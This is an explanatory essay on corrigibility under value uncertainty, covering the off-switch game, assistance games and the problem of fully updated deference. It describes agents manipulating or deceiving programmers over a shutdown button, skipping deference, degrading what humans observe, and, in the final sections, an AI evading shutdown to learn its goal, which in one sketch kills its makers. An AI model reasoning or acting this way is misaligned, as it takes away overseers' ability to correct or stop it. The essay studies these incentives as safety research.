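# Empirical and logical uncertainty about an AI's values, and what each means for human correction

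## Two ways an AI can be uncertain about its own values

Corrigibility is the property of an AI that cooperates when its makers try to correct it, change its goals or shut it down. *Corrigibility* (Soares, Fallenstein and colleagues, 2015) introduced the notion to AI research. Some proposals aim for corrigibility by building an AI that pursues values it does not yet know, in the hope that it will treat a person's objection as evidence about what it should do. How well this works depends on whether the unknown is a fact about people, which the AI can learn by observing them, or the result of a calculation that nobody has carried out, which more computing could settle.

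### Why a fixed goal works against correction

Soares and colleagues ask at least four things of a corrigible agent:

1. It tolerates its programmers' attempts to alter it or turn it off, and preferably helps them.
2. It does not manipulate or deceive the programmers.
3. It tends to repair safety measures, such as a shutdown button, when they break, or at least reports the fault.
4. It keeps the programmers' power to correct it intact as it builds new systems or rewrites itself, so that any agent it creates is corrigible too.

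This requires much more than obeying an off switch. An agent that first persuades its operator that all is well, then stops when the operator presses the button, meets the first demand but fails the second. An agent that stops while a program it launched earlier keeps running fails the fourth.

The difficulty comes from the usual model of a goal-directed agent. Theorists give the agent a utility function, which assigns a number to each outcome, and the agent tries to make that number as high as it can on average. The Astral Codex Ten blog essay *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) uses the example of an AI whose utility function counts paperclips, and whose makers later decide they want staples instead. The AI ranks outcomes only by the number of paperclips, so it gives a low score to letting its makers reprogram it, which would lead to fewer paperclips.

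Knowing that its makers meant staples from the start gives the AI no reason to switch goals. Soares and colleagues point out that an agent that maximises a function U still judges a switch to another function U\* by the standard of U, even after learning that its programmers intended U\*. If anything, the discovery gives it a reason to hide the mismatch until the programmers can no longer do anything about it.

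Rewarding an agent for shutting down can give it a reason to manipulate its programmers. Soares and colleagues model this in three steps: the agent acts, the programmers press the button or leave it alone, and the agent acts again. Suppose, with invented numbers, that carrying on is worth 10 to the agent, shutting down on request is worth 2, and the programmers are equally likely to press or not. The agent expects 6 if it leaves them alone and 9 if it deceives them into never pressing, assuming the deception reduces its total by 1. If the reward for shutting down rises to 20, leaving them alone is worth 15, but frightening them into pressing is worth 20. The agent gains nothing from influencing them only if carrying on and shutting down are worth the same to it. Utility indifference builds in this balance, but Soares and colleagues found that it fails the fourth demand: the agent will not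 give up any utility, however little, to make the machinery it builds obey the button.

### An agent that does not know its goal

The other fix is to leave the goal open. Astral Codex Ten describes a person who writes down a utility function, seals it in an envelope, locks it in a safe deposit box, and tells an AI to maximise whatever is on the paper. The AI guesses paperclips and makes some. When the owner says the guess is wrong, the AI stops, because its only goal is to maximise what is on the paper. If the owner adds that the word on the paper is "staples", the AI starts making staples. Unlike the paperclip maximiser, this AI has a reason to ask for the owner's opinion.

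Suppose the AI thinks paperclips and staples are equally likely to be the right thing to make, and that making the right thing is worth 1 and the wrong thing 0. Acting on a guess is worth 0.5 on average. Asking first is worth 1, minus whatever is lost by asking. The difference of 0.5, before subtracting that loss, is the value of information, meaning how much better an agent expects to do if it learns something before it acts.

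Formally, the agent has one utility function whose values differ between possible worlds. Arbital's *Moral uncertainty*, an entry in an online encyclopedia with many articles on AI alignment, gives the example of an agent for whom eating cake is worth 8 if Lee Harvey Oswald shot John F. Kennedy and 10 if Kennedy shot Oswald. The agent therefore has a reason to study political history.

The same entry describes a limit to this idea, which is that uncertainty about values affects an agent's behavior only to the extent that the agent sees some way to reduce it. Suppose the right function is U₁ if a quantum coin came up heads and U₂ if it came up tails, and the coin landed inside a sealed box that explosives then destroyed. If the agent thinks it can never find out how the coin landed, it will behave exactly like an agent that is certain its function is 0.5·U₁ + 0.5·U₂. It is still uncertain,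 but its uncertainty no longer gives it any reason to ask questions or to listen.

Soares and colleagues considered utility uncertainty in 2015 and did not think it would be enough, because an agent can be unsure what its utility function is under a definition that is itself mistaken. That objection applies to every version, but the versions differ in what could reduce the uncertainty and who holds the missing information.

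### The coin and the digit of pi

If a friend tosses a coin and covers it with a cup, thinking won't help you work out whether it landed heads or tails, so someone has to lift the cup.

The definition of pi already fixes whether its 87,653rd digit is even or odd, and anyone with a computer can work out the answer without any new information from outside. Most people are nevertheless as unsure about the digit as they are about the coin, and would accept the same odds on both.

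*Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen and colleagues, 2016) uses an unseen coin toss and a digit of pi to distinguish two kinds of uncertainty. Empirical uncertainty is not knowing a fact about the world that only observation can settle. Logical uncertainty is not knowing what follows from information one already has, because one has not done the calculation. The paper illustrates both with a computer that has an input wire and an output wire. Someone who knows the program may be unsure of the output because the input depends on a coin toss they did not see. They may also know the input but be unsure of the output because they have not had time to work out what the program does.

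Probability theory handles uncertainty about the coin well but doesn't allow uncertainty about the digit. Its laws require that if A implies B, then B is at least as probable as A. Suppose the 87,653rd digit is a 7. Then "1 + 1 = 2" implies "the digit is a 7", as it implies every mathematical truth, so a perfect reasoner must be as sure of the digit as of the sum. The laws in effect describe a reasoner who has already finished every calculation. Garrabrant and colleagues constructed an algorithm that assigns sensible probabilities to unproven mathematical statements and improves them as it computes for longer. They call it impractical because it uses computing resources inefficiently and its guarantees hold only in the long run. Still, it shows that it can be reasonable to consider a digit 70% likely to be even, although the digit is definitely either even or odd.

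Real agents have both kinds of uncertainty because they are bounded, meaning they have too little computing power to work out every consequence of what they know. *Embedded Agency* (2019), a survey of open problems in the theory of such agents, contrasts them with Alexei, a character who plays a video game and can hold the entire game in his head. Alexei may wonder which game he is playing, but once he knows that, he knows what every button press will do.

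Whether uncertainty is empirical or logical depends on what the agent already knows. *Embedded Agency* points out that an agent could in principle know the laws of physics and the starting state of its universe exactly, and be unsure only of what follows from them. That agent's uncertainty about the coin under the cup would be logical, because it could in principle calculate the answer. Observation can also resolve logical uncertainty, as when a person looks up a digit of pi. The uncertainty is still logical because the person could calculate the digit instead.

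### Values as V = f(e)

An AI can have either kind of uncertainty about its goal. In the sealed envelope case, the uncertainty is empirical, as with the coin under the cup. The AI's values are written on a piece of paper that the owner has seen and the AI has not. For a case of logical uncertainty, as with the digit of pi, suppose that the designers give the AI a long computer program and tell it to value whatever the program would print. The AI and the designers can read every line, but nobody has run the program, and it may take longer to run than anyone can wait. MIRI's *New report* (2015), which announced a paper on logical uncertainty, describes a reasoner in this position, one that knows the programming language and the program but not the output. Such a program is a value-defining procedure, meaning a fully specified calculation whose output is, by definition, what the agent should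 value.

One piece of notation covers both cases:

V = f(e)

Here V is the values the agent is trying to satisfy, e is a set of facts about people, and f is a procedure the agent applies to those facts. In the envelope case, e is the writing on the paper and f just reads it. In the program case, e is empty or already known to the agent, and the only difficulty is carrying out f.

A mix of both kinds of uncertainty is more typical. Suppose a town puts an AI in charge of an empty plot of land, for which residents have proposed forty uses. Let e be every resident's ranking of the forty. Let f be the rule that picks the ordering with the fewest pairwise disagreements with those rankings, summed over all residents, with some way of breaking ties. Until the ballots come in, the AI is empirically uncertain about V. Once it has every ballot, V is determined, but the AI still does not know what it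 is. Forty uses can be ordered in about 8 × 10⁴⁷ ways, far too many to check one by one. Cleverer methods shorten the search, often greatly, but until one of them finishes, the AI's remaining uncertainty is logical.

The agent's overall uncertainty about V splits along the same line. Its probability that V equals some particular v is

P(V = v) = Σₑ P(e) · P(f(e) = v | e),

where the sum runs over every version of the facts that the agent thinks possible. The first factor is the agent's doubt about people, and the second is its doubt about its own unfinished arithmetic. For Alexei, the second factor is always 0 or 1. *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* spells out this standard picture, in which utility depends only on the world, so that nobody who has taken in all the information about the world can have any doubt left about utility. A bounded agent can know everything in e and be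 as unsure of V as before.

New facts and further computing change the agent's beliefs about f(e), but not which procedure f it uses. Skalse and Shovelain's *Updating Utility Functions* describes similar design goals for an agent, which should look for information that clarifies its indirectly specified utility function and resist attempts to move it away from that specification. Such an agent would therefore respond quite differently to "you have misread what we want" than to "we gave you the wrong rule for working out what we want."

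Designers specify V indirectly, through f, because f can be much easier to write down. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist at Berkeley, defends this approach in an exchange published on Astral Codex Ten. He argues that someone who writes down a correct algorithm for the square root of a trillion-digit number has made real progress, even if he cannot name a single digit of the answer. Arbital's *Problem of fully updated deference* makes a similar point about an f that takes in a complete physical description of the universe and returns what people truly value. Such a rule would plausibly be far shorter than a direct description of those values, although nobody has yet written an acceptable one.

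Most actual proposals leave the agent with both kinds of uncertainty, in different proportions. Inverse reinforcement learning, which infers people's goals from their actions, has taught computers to fly model helicopters by watching a skilled human pilot. The researchers left only a few numbers open in their model of flight, so the calculation was manageable and nearly everything the computer lacked was data. An assistance game, a model in which a robot tries to satisfy a human's preferences that only the human knows, resembles this on a larger scale, but the human is no longer a pilot doing one task well. The Astral Codex Ten essay observes that its author spent the day writing, deleting and cursing the keyboard, and asks whether this shows a preference for doing so. Any f that starts from behaviour needs an answer to that, along with rules for mistakes, moods and changes of mind. Applying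 such rules to everything a person has ever done is a large calculation, which would remain to be done even with a complete record of the behaviour.

Definitions at the other end appeal to reflection. Arbital's *Indirect decision theory* takes the utility of a world to be how good the definition's author would judge that world after an idealised process of reflection. This is a form of indirect normativity, which means giving an AI its values by describing a process that would determine them instead of listing them. In *A formalization of indirect normativity*, Christiano (2012) worked out what he believed was the first precise version that would not obviously end in disaster, though he doubted that it solved the problem of controlling AI. The facts in such a definition are what one person knows, cares about and finds persuasive. The procedure is the reflection, which no one has gone through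 because it is idealised. A perfect scan of the person's brain would supply e, but f(e) would still have to be computed.

### What "stop" could tell the agent

Suppose a person tells one of these agents to stop. The hope behind the approach is that the agent will reason as its makers do. Arbital phrases the makers' reasoning as "we know something about your ideal target that you don't". An agent that accepts this has its own reason to comply. It defers, letting the human's decision replace its own, because it expects a better result by its own values. The off-switch game, a small mathematical model of a robot that can let a person turn it off, shows when this reasoning holds.

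The claim is plainly true in the envelope case, because the owner has read the paper and "stop" passes on part of what it contains. It is much harder to defend in the program case. The designers have not run the program, so a designer who shouts "stop" is guessing at the output, as the agent is, and the agent may well guess better. In the town, once every ballot is in, a resident who protests against the fountain may be repeating what her ballot already records. Or she may have seen a flaw in the AI's unfinished search, in which case her protest is useful because it points to the flaw, regardless of how much she hates fountains.

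Under any design of the form V = f(e), the agent's own values give it a reason to obey a human "stop" if the instruction provides information about V that the agent could not get by watching people or thinking for longer. Without such information, the agent may be deeply unsure of its values and still have no reason to listen.

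## Values as unknown facts about people

In the envelope case, the owner has read the paper and the AI has not. An assistance game turns that situation into a game for two players, a human and a robot. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016), in *Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, gave it the form that later work on off switches builds on. Chance first picks a starting state of the world, s, and a parameter θ that fixes what the human wants. The human sees θ, while the robot knows only how likely each θ is. At every step both players see the state, choose actions h and r, and watch what the other does. Both then receive the same reward,

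R(s, h, r; θ).

The robot receives the same reward as the human, so learning what she wants helps it do well. In the notation V = f(e), e is θ and f is the reward formula, which both players know.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues found two flaws in using ordinary inverse reinforcement learning to build helpful machines. First, a robot that watched someone make coffee every morning and adopted the preference it inferred would end up wanting coffee for itself. In an assistance game, the robot wants the person to have coffee. Second, inverse reinforcement learning assumes the person acts as if nobody were watching. Someone who makes coffee as efficiently as possible teaches the robot less than someone who explains the steps and shows it where she keeps the spare beans.

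A person can benefit from choosing actions that teach a robot her values. In one example, a human values each paperclip at θ and each staple at 1 − θ. She makes two items while the robot watches, and then the robot makes either 90 of one kind or 50 of each. Suppose every θ between 0 and 1 is equally likely, and hers is 0.49. If she considered only her own two items, she would make two staples, worth 1.02. The robot would conclude that she prefers staples and make 90 of them, worth 45.9 to her. If she instead makes one of each, her own items are worth 0.02 less, but a robot that infers she cares about both makes 50 of each, worth 50. Her best choice depends on what the robot will infer from it, and the same is true when she decides whether to switch the robot off.

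### Deriving the off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) reduces the question of shutdown to a single decision. A robot is considering one action, which would be worth U to a human. The human knows U, but the robot has only a probability distribution over it. The robot can do three things.

1. It can act at once, bypassing the human. On average this is worth E[U].
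2. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0.
3. It can defer: it announces the action and waits, and the human either lets it go ahead or switches it off.

A rational human lets the action go ahead when U is at least 0 and presses the switch otherwise. Deferring therefore yields U in the first case and 0 in the second, so its expected value is E[max(U, 0)].

Whatever U turns out to be, max(U, 0) is at least as large as U and at least as large as 0. The same holds on average, so

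E[max(U, 0)] ≥ max(E[U], 0).

Deferring is never worse than the better of the other two options, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks U could be either positive or negative. When E[U] is positive, the gain from deferring equals the average harm the human would prevent by pressing the switch. When E[U] is negative, the gain equals the average benefit the robot would miss by switching itself off.

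The result depends on the link between the human's choice and U. Suppose a random event unrelated to U, instead of a person, decided whether the robot went ahead, with probability q that it did. Waiting would then be worth q·E[U], which lies between 0 and E[U], so waiting would never beat the better of acting and switching off.

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues compare their result to a theorem that the statistician I. J. Good proved in 1967. Good considered someone who must choose one action from a set and can first learn, for free, which of several possibilities E is the true one. His theorem says that

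Σ P(E) · max E[utility of an action | E] ≥ max E[utility of an action],

where the sum runs over the possibilities and each "max" picks the best action available. The proof is short. After learning, the person can still choose the action that looked best beforehand, and averaged over everything she might learn, that action is worth exactly what it was worth before. Switching to a better action whenever the news recommends one can only raise the average. In the off-switch game the news is the human's decision, which tells the robot whether U is positive or negative.

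Russell's *Human Compatible* (2019) gives a numerical example of this, which Neth's *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed* (2025), a philosophical critique of the game, retells. Rob, an AI assistant, is deciding whether to book an expensive hotel for Alice. As far as Rob knows, the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anything from −40 to 60. Booking is worth 10 on average and doing nothing is worth 0. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, in which case the booking is worth 30 on average, and a 40% chance that she refuses, which is worth 0. Asking is therefore worth 0.6 × 30 = 18. This is 8 more than booking without asking, because Alice has a 40% chance of preventing a booking that would be worth −20 to her on average.

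### A human who makes mistakes

Alice may press the wrong button. The next calculation extends Russell's example and comes from neither his book nor the papers. Suppose that Alice gives the wrong answer with probability p, whatever U is. When she answers correctly, deferring is worth 18 on average, as before. When she answers wrongly, she refuses every good booking and approves every bad one, which is worth 0.4 × (−20) = −8. Deferring is then worth

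18(1 − p) − 8p = 18 − 26p.

This is more than the 10 that Rob gets by booking at once as long as p is below 8/26, or about 0.31, so Rob does better by asking even if Alice is wrong almost a third of the time. At p = 0.5 her answer is no better than a coin toss, and deferring is worth only 5.

The 26 is the average absolute value of U. In general, deferring is better when p is smaller than the gain from deferring to a perfect human divided by this average, and that gain shrinks quickly as the robot grows more confident. Neth considers a case where Rob thinks the hotel is worth between −10 and 90 to Alice and is therefore 90% sure that she would like it. Booking is now worth 40, and asking a perfect Alice is worth 40.5. If she is wrong more than about 1.2% of the time, Rob does better by booking without asking.

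Hadfield-Menell and colleagues accept that a robot should sometimes overrule a person. If a self-driving car is taking a toddler to preschool on her own, it would be irresponsible to offer her an off switch, because the car is nearly certain about what it should do and the toddler is a poor judge of driving. They also consider people who make fewer mistakes when more is at stake. In this model, the person lets an action go ahead with probability 1/(1 + e^(−U/β)), where U is the action's value to them and a larger β means more mistakes. With β = 10, Alice would approve a booking worth −10 to her about 27% of the time, and one worth −40 only about 2% of the time. In Russell's example she would be wrong 14% of the time overall, and deferring to her would still be worth about 16.5. If she made the same number of mistakes regardless of the stakes, deferring would be worth 14.4.

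For a robot whose belief about U is a bell curve with mean μ and variance σ², the gain from deferring has an exact formula:

Δ = σ² · E[π′(U)] − |μ| · P(C).

Here π(U) is the chance that the human lets the action go ahead, π′(U) is how steeply that chance rises with U, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. The first term grows with the robot's uncertainty and with how closely her decisions track what is good for her. The second is what the robot would lose if her interventions were random. If the robot is certain of U, the first term is zero and the robot defers only to a human who never errs. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game*, a 2025 paper, reached the same condition in a different model, where a robot with an imperfect human keeps its off switch only if it is uncertain.

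Designers could therefore make the robot more willing to wait by making it more uncertain than its evidence warrants, but this would also make it less useful. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues calculated that the average value of the game is highest when the robot is exactly as uncertain as its evidence justifies. The loss from any further uncertainty grows with the number of actions the robot has to choose from.

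### Uncertainty and expected information

Michael Cohen argues in *Utility uncertainty vs. expected information gain*, a short post on the AI Alignment Forum, that an agent acts conservatively because it expects to learn more, not simply because it is uncertain. An uncertain agent that expects to learn nothing more, like the one with the destroyed coin, just acts on the average of its possible utility functions. Cohen measures expected learning by how poorly the agent expects its present beliefs to approximate the beliefs it will hold some number of steps later.

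The hotel example supports his point. In each of the four rows below, Rob is uncertain over a range 100 wide, so by the usual measure he is equally uncertain in all of them. The first two columns of results in the middle rows are Russell's and Neth's figures, and the other results come from the same arithmetic.

| Possible value of the booking | Book at once | Ask a perfect Alice | Gain from asking | Information in her answer | Error rate at which the gain is gone |
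|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| −50 to 50 | 0 | 12.5 | 12.5 | 1 bit | 50% |
| −40 to 60 | 10 | 18 | 8 | 0.97 bits | 31% |
| −10 to 90 | 40 | 40.5 | 0.5 | 0.47 bits | 1.2% |
| 0 to 100 | 50 | 50 | 0 | 0 bits | 0% |

In the last row, Rob has no idea whether Alice would love the hotel or barely notice it, but he has no reason to ask, because she would say yes either way.

Expected information still doesn't quite measure what Rob gains by asking. Between the second and third rows, the information in Alice's answer falls by half, but the gain from asking falls to a sixteenth of its previous value. In the last row, Rob could learn a great deal by asking her exactly how much she likes the hotel, but he would book it whatever she said. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (Nguyen-Hien, Teh and colleagues, 2026) makes this objection to AI assistants that choose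 whichever question reduces their uncertainty most, since they may pick questions whose answers make no difference to the task. The value of information avoids this problem because it counts only what would change the agent's action for the better.

Cohen added that an agent following its own plan soon runs out of things it expects to learn. Rohin Shah, an AI safety researcher, pointed out in a comment that the theorem Cohen cited covers only the long run and does not show how quickly this happens. Cohen agreed, but said he believed the total expected gain over all time is finite, in which case the agent must eventually expect to learn almost nothing. The reason to defer would then fade, which leads to the problem called fully updated deference.

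Shah accepted the main point. He said he speaks of "utility uncertainty" because that describes the change to the code, which replaces one reward function with a distribution over many. Wei Dai, another commenter, linked two earlier attempts to get corrigibility from utility uncertainty, one of them Arbital's, and said that neither had seemed very promising. Shah had different doubts. He thought it was hard to write down a set of candidate utility functions that is sure to include the true one, a difficulty he associated with Ryan Carey's work on misspecified agents. He also thought it was hard to say how strongly a given behaviour should count as evidence for one candidate over another, because no fact about the world settles this. If both problems were solved, he would be content with an AI that maximised expected utility even if it stopped people from shutting it down, which he described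 as "aligned but not corrigible."

### When the AI knows things the human does not

In the off-switch game, the human knows everything that matters and the AI knows less. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2025) give both players private information. They find that the AI can then do best by sometimes not deferring to the human, even when it wants exactly what the human wants and the human is perfectly rational.

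One of their examples is about deleting files. A human asks an AI to write code that will delete some files. Her computer runs version 1.0 or 2.0 of its operating system, with equal probability, and only she knows which. The AI's code is equally likely to be legacy code, written for 1.0, or modern code, written for 2.0, and only the AI knows which. The AI can run the code, leave it unrun, which is worth 0, or ask. Running it is worth the following to both of them:

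| | Legacy code | Modern code |
|---|---|---|
| Version 1.0 | +3 | −5 |
| Version 2.0 | −1 | +5 |

Suppose the AI always asks. A human on version 1.0 faces an even chance of +3 or −5 and refuses. On version 2.0 she faces an even chance of −1 or +5 and approves, which is worth 2 on average. Since she has version 2.0 half the time, always asking is worth 1 on average.

The AI does better if it runs legacy code without asking and asks only about modern code. Running legacy code yields +3 or −1, for an average of 1. Because the AI never asks about legacy code, the human can infer from its question that the code is modern. She then refuses on version 1.0 and approves on 2.0, for an average of 2.5. The whole plan averages 1.75, and Garber and colleagues prove that no plan does better.

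Telling the human more sometimes solves the problem. If the AI can pass on everything it knows, there is always a best plan in which it defers every time. Here a single word, "legacy" or "modern", would be enough. The human would then approve only the two good combinations, and always deferring would be worth 2. But Garber and colleagues also prove that when the AI can't pass on everything it knows, letting it say more can make it defer less. Limiting what the human can tell the AI can also make the AI defer less.

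Giving the human better information can also make the AI ask her less often. In a variant with three versions of the operating system, the AI always asks when she sees only the first digit of the version number. When she sees the whole number, the best plan is for the AI to run one type of code without asking, and the average payoff rises from 1 to 4/3. More information gives the pair new ways to separate good cases from bad ones, and the best of these may involve asking less often.

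These proofs show that such cases exist, but Garber and colleagues leave open how often they arise in real life. A more basic objection is that the human has no reason to complain if skipping the question gives her a higher payoff. Garber and colleagues answer that the payoff in a model may leave out part of what people care about, so an AI that avoids shutdown to maximise it may still be doing something they would object to. The objection therefore succeeds only if the payoff includes everything people care about, and people wanted an off switch because they doubted that it did.

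The AI may also prefer that the human know less. Garber and colleagues model a person who decides without considering why the AI is asking, and find that better information can leave her worse off. In that case, the AI has an incentive to give her less of it. Emmons, Oesterheld and colleagues (2024), in *Observation Interference in Partially Observable Assistance Games*, study this incentive in assistants whose actions leave the human with a less informative view of the world.

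### Agents that might refuse to listen

Neth doubts that real AI agents would meet the conditions of Good's theorem, one of which is that the agent maximises expected utility. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and an agent that follows one of them can rationally turn down free information because it might be misleading. Agents that refuse to assign exact probabilities can also prefer not to know. Neth grants that avoiding building such agents is a reasonable response, but he thinks it has a drawback, since many people are cautious in these ways and might want an AI that acts for them to be cautious too.

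The theorem also assumes that the agent is certain it will update its beliefs by the rule that probability theory prescribes. Neth's dissertation, *Non-Ideal Decision Theory* (2023), gives the example of a teacher marking essays who prefers not to see the students' names, because she knows she might give too much weight to the A that George got last time. If she were sure of weighing that grade correctly, knowing it could only help her, but since she is not, she may be better off without it.

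An AI has reasons for similar doubts. Updating correctly is computationally intractable in general, so any real agent will at best approximate it, and a machine can malfunction. Neth shows that if an agent has any chance of updating wrongly, however small, there is some situation in which it should refuse free information. Rob's uncertainty about what Alice wants is empirical, but his uncertainty about what he will conclude from her answer is partly logical. Even if a model treats all uncertainty about values as uncertainty about facts about people, the agent must still be able to reliably work out what those facts imply.

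This objection applies only if the agent hears the human's decision and then decides for itself what to do. If Alice's refusal cancels the booking automatically, Rob does not need to update. In that case Neth's other objection applies, that Alice's signals may be misleading. She might misspeak, lie about what she wants or deceive herself, so a confident Rob will prefer not to let her decide.

The two cases show that deferring and learning are different, although the off-switch game treats them alike. If Alice gives the wrong answer 2% of the time, then for the Rob who is 90% sure about the hotel, handing her the decision is worth slightly less than 40. Hearing her answer and then choosing for himself is worth exactly 40, because he would book even if she said no. He is therefore willing to listen to her but not to let her decide. In Russell's original example, Rob stops handing over the decision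 when Alice's error rate reaches about 31%, which is also the rate above which he would book despite a refusal.

Neth thinks this undermines the purpose of the game, which was appealing because the robot would defer to people even if its designers had not specified their preferences correctly. Once signals can mislead, whether the robot defers depends on its initial beliefs about those preferences, which are presumably just as hard to get right. If Rob starts out nearly certain that people would like a climate fix that permanently turns the sky orange, he may carry it out without asking.

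As the table above shows, this criticism is strongest for robots that are confident and mistaken, which are the ones people would most want to stop. A robot that is evenly torn will defer even to a human who is wrong almost half the time, so mild human error has little effect on its deference. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledged a further weakness in their model, where the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about U. A robot with other sources might disable its switch, consult them, and then decide. *The Veto Variable*, a 2026 paper on human override, still lists all of these conditions: a robot with well-calibrated uncertainty, a human whose interventions are a good enough guide to what she wants, and no better way for the robot to find out.

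### What working assistance games have measured

For years researchers could solve only tiny assistance games, often with ten or fewer possible goals. Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025), in *AssistanceZero*, built one in a version of Minecraft with more than 10⁴⁰⁰ possible goals. A human player sees the plan of a house, and the assistant has to help her build it without seeing the plan, by watching what she does. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them both a point.

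A standard reinforcement learning method failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's guesses about blocks were wrong, so it learned to build little or nothing. AssistanceZero separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. One part of a neural network predicts the house, another predicts what the human will do next, and a search program uses both to plan. With a simulated human, this assistant built 26% of the house, and the human needed 179 building actions instead of 245. An assistant trained to imitate an expert helper, the way companies train chatbots at an early stage, built about 3% and saved the human about four actions.

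Laidlaw and colleagues then tested the assistants with people, who each built the same house alone and with three different helpers. Participants rated the helpfulness of the AssistanceZero assistant at 3.1 out of 5, the imitating assistant at 1.7 and an expert human at 4.0. They were impressed by how the AssistanceZero assistant took corrections. If it had built a wall too high and the player broke one or two of the extra blocks, it removed the others itself. The theory predicts this, since breaking a block is evidence about the plan. But the assistant had no off switch, and nobody tested whether it would let a player stop it. The researchers also tried to get the standard method to do more by rewarding the assistant only for its own blocks. They warn that this could be dangerous, because it may give the assistant a reason to keep the human from building.

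*Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) studies how well a human and an assistant can do together over many rounds. The human's preference may change from round to round, and the assistant sees only what she does and the reward that follows. The paper gives the first efficient methods with a proven guarantee. Over many rounds, the pair's average reward approaches at least 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, of what the best fixed pair of strategies would have earned. The paper also proves that no efficient method can guarantee a larger share unless a widely held conjecture in computer science is false, so the limit comes from computation even though the assistant lacks only facts about a person.

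Nguyen-Hien and colleagues brought the framework to assistants built on language models, which often receive vague requests. Their system, REVOIR, lists several guesses at what the user means and gives each a weight. Before asking a question, it simulates the possible answers and estimates how much better it would do after hearing them. It asks only if that improvement is worth the trouble to the user. On a test that involved planning household tasks around a user's preferences, REVOIR satisfied 56–59% of the preferences. An assistant specially trained to ask questions satisfied 44% and asked about five times as many questions. REVOIR also beat an assistant that always asked, by about 6 percentage points. Another language model played the user, so the test did not measure how real people would answer.

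REVOIR asks fewer questions when the user can easily correct it afterwards. In the hotel example, suppose cancelling a booking she dislikes lowers Alice's payoff by 10, and answering a question lowers it by 5. Booking first and letting her cancel is worth 18 − 0.4 × 10 = 14, while asking first is worth 13, so Rob should book. If cancelling lowers her payoff by 20, booking first is worth only 10 and he should ask. An agent of this kind asks before acting when it expects mistakes to be hard to undo, which is desirable if its estimate of the difficulty is right. Nguyen-Hien and colleagues found that ordinary reasoning models, which have no such calculation built in, did not adapt in this way. These models asked fewer clarifying questions as they put more effort into reasoning.

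## What is left of deference once the facts are learned

An agent that asks questions only because it lacks facts has less reason to ask with every answer it gets. In an Arbital entry, Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, argued that an agent that defers only to learn stops deferring once it has learned what it can. He called this the problem of fully updated deference. He also argued that an agent able to foresee that it will stop deferring may resist shutdown now, while it is still unsure what it wants.

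### Yudkowsky's six policies

Yudkowsky's AI considers three utility functions, U₁, U₂ and U₃, and initially gives each a probability of 1/3. No single outcome does well under all three. The AI also believes that people's behaviour depends on which function is true. If U₂ is true, for example, people left to themselves would pursue something close to U₂ and get a fairly good result by its standard.

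The AI comes to favour U₁ and starts acting on it. Then it sees its programmers walking towards the shutdown button. It believes they would not do that if U₁ were true, so it rules out U₁ and splits its belief evenly between U₂ and U₃. Yudkowsky at first allows it five policies: carry on with U₁, switch to U₂, switch to U₃, maximise the average of U₂ and U₃, or shut down and let the humans pursue whatever they value.

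He gives no scores, but invented ones make the comparison easier to follow. Suppose the best outcome the AI can reach for any one function scores 1 under that function and 0 under the others, the best compromise scores 0.4 under each, and humans left alone reach an outcome that scores 0.6 under the true function.

| What the AI does | Score if U₂ is true | Score if U₃ is true | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
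| Carries on with U₁ | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Switches to U₂ | 1 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Switches to U₃ | 0 | 1 | 0.5 |
| Makes the best compromise | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| Shuts down | 0.6 | 0.6 | 0.6 |

Maximising the average of U₂ and U₃ here means betting on one of them, since a bet is worth more than the compromise. Shutting down is worth more still. In Yudkowsky's notation, the AI prefers to shut down whenever

0.5·U₂(u) + 0.5·U₃(u) < 0.5·U₂(v₂) + 0.5·U₃(v₃),

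where u is the best outcome the AI can reach for the average, and v₂ and v₃ are the outcomes humans would bring about in the worlds where U₂ and U₃ are true. With the numbers above, the left side is 0.5 and the right side is 0.6.

The AI is much better than the humans at reaching a goal, but it defers to them because they know which goal to aim at. The value of that knowledge depends on how well the AI could do without it. If the only candidates are U₂, which counts paperclips, and U₃, which counts staples, the AI can fill half the universe with each, and Yudkowsky expects this to beat anything humans would plausibly do. The case for deferring is stronger when there are more candidates. With a million equally likely candidates and no useful compromise, a guess would achieve on average one millionth of what the AI could achieve if it knew the goal, and the humans would only have to do better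 than that.

Yudkowsky then adds a sixth policy, which the off-switch game leaves out. The AI evades shutdown, gathers all the evidence it can about which function is true, and then maximises that function. If the evidence leaves no doubt, this scores 1 minus the loss from learning, which includes the delay, the resources used and any damage the AI does while it evades its programmers. Deferring is better only if that loss is more than 0.4.

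An AI may be able to learn the facts it lacks very easily. In a sketch by Astral Codex Ten, an AI plans to fill the universe with paperclips in humanity's favourite colour, which it believes is blue. Its makers rush to turn it off and argue that it should let them, because they know the colour and it doesn't. The AI asks what the colour is. They tell it the colour is red, and it kills them and makes red paperclips.

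The AI need not learn perfectly either. Suppose the evidence leads it to the true function with probability q, and otherwise to a wrong one that scores 0. If learning lowers its score by c, its expected score from learning is q − c. An AI that could become 90% reliable by giving up 0.1 would expect 0.8, above the 0.6 for shutting down. Once it is more than 60% sure of one function, acting on that function without further learning also has a higher expected score than shutting down.

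### Resisting while still unsure

When the programmers try to shut down the AI in the example, it considers the two functions equally likely. A robot in the off-switch game would be most willing to defer at this point. But this AI can also stay on and learn which function is right, which is worth 1 − c, while shutting down is worth 0.6. These values are the same however unsure it is today.

Yudkowsky argues more generally that if people can predict that an AI will want to run things without human interference once it has seen all the evidence, a sufficiently capable AI can predict this too. A consistent reasoner that knows what it will conclude already acts on that conclusion. He thinks the AI would not need to be superhuman to notice this, and that reasoning somewhat below the human level might be enough.

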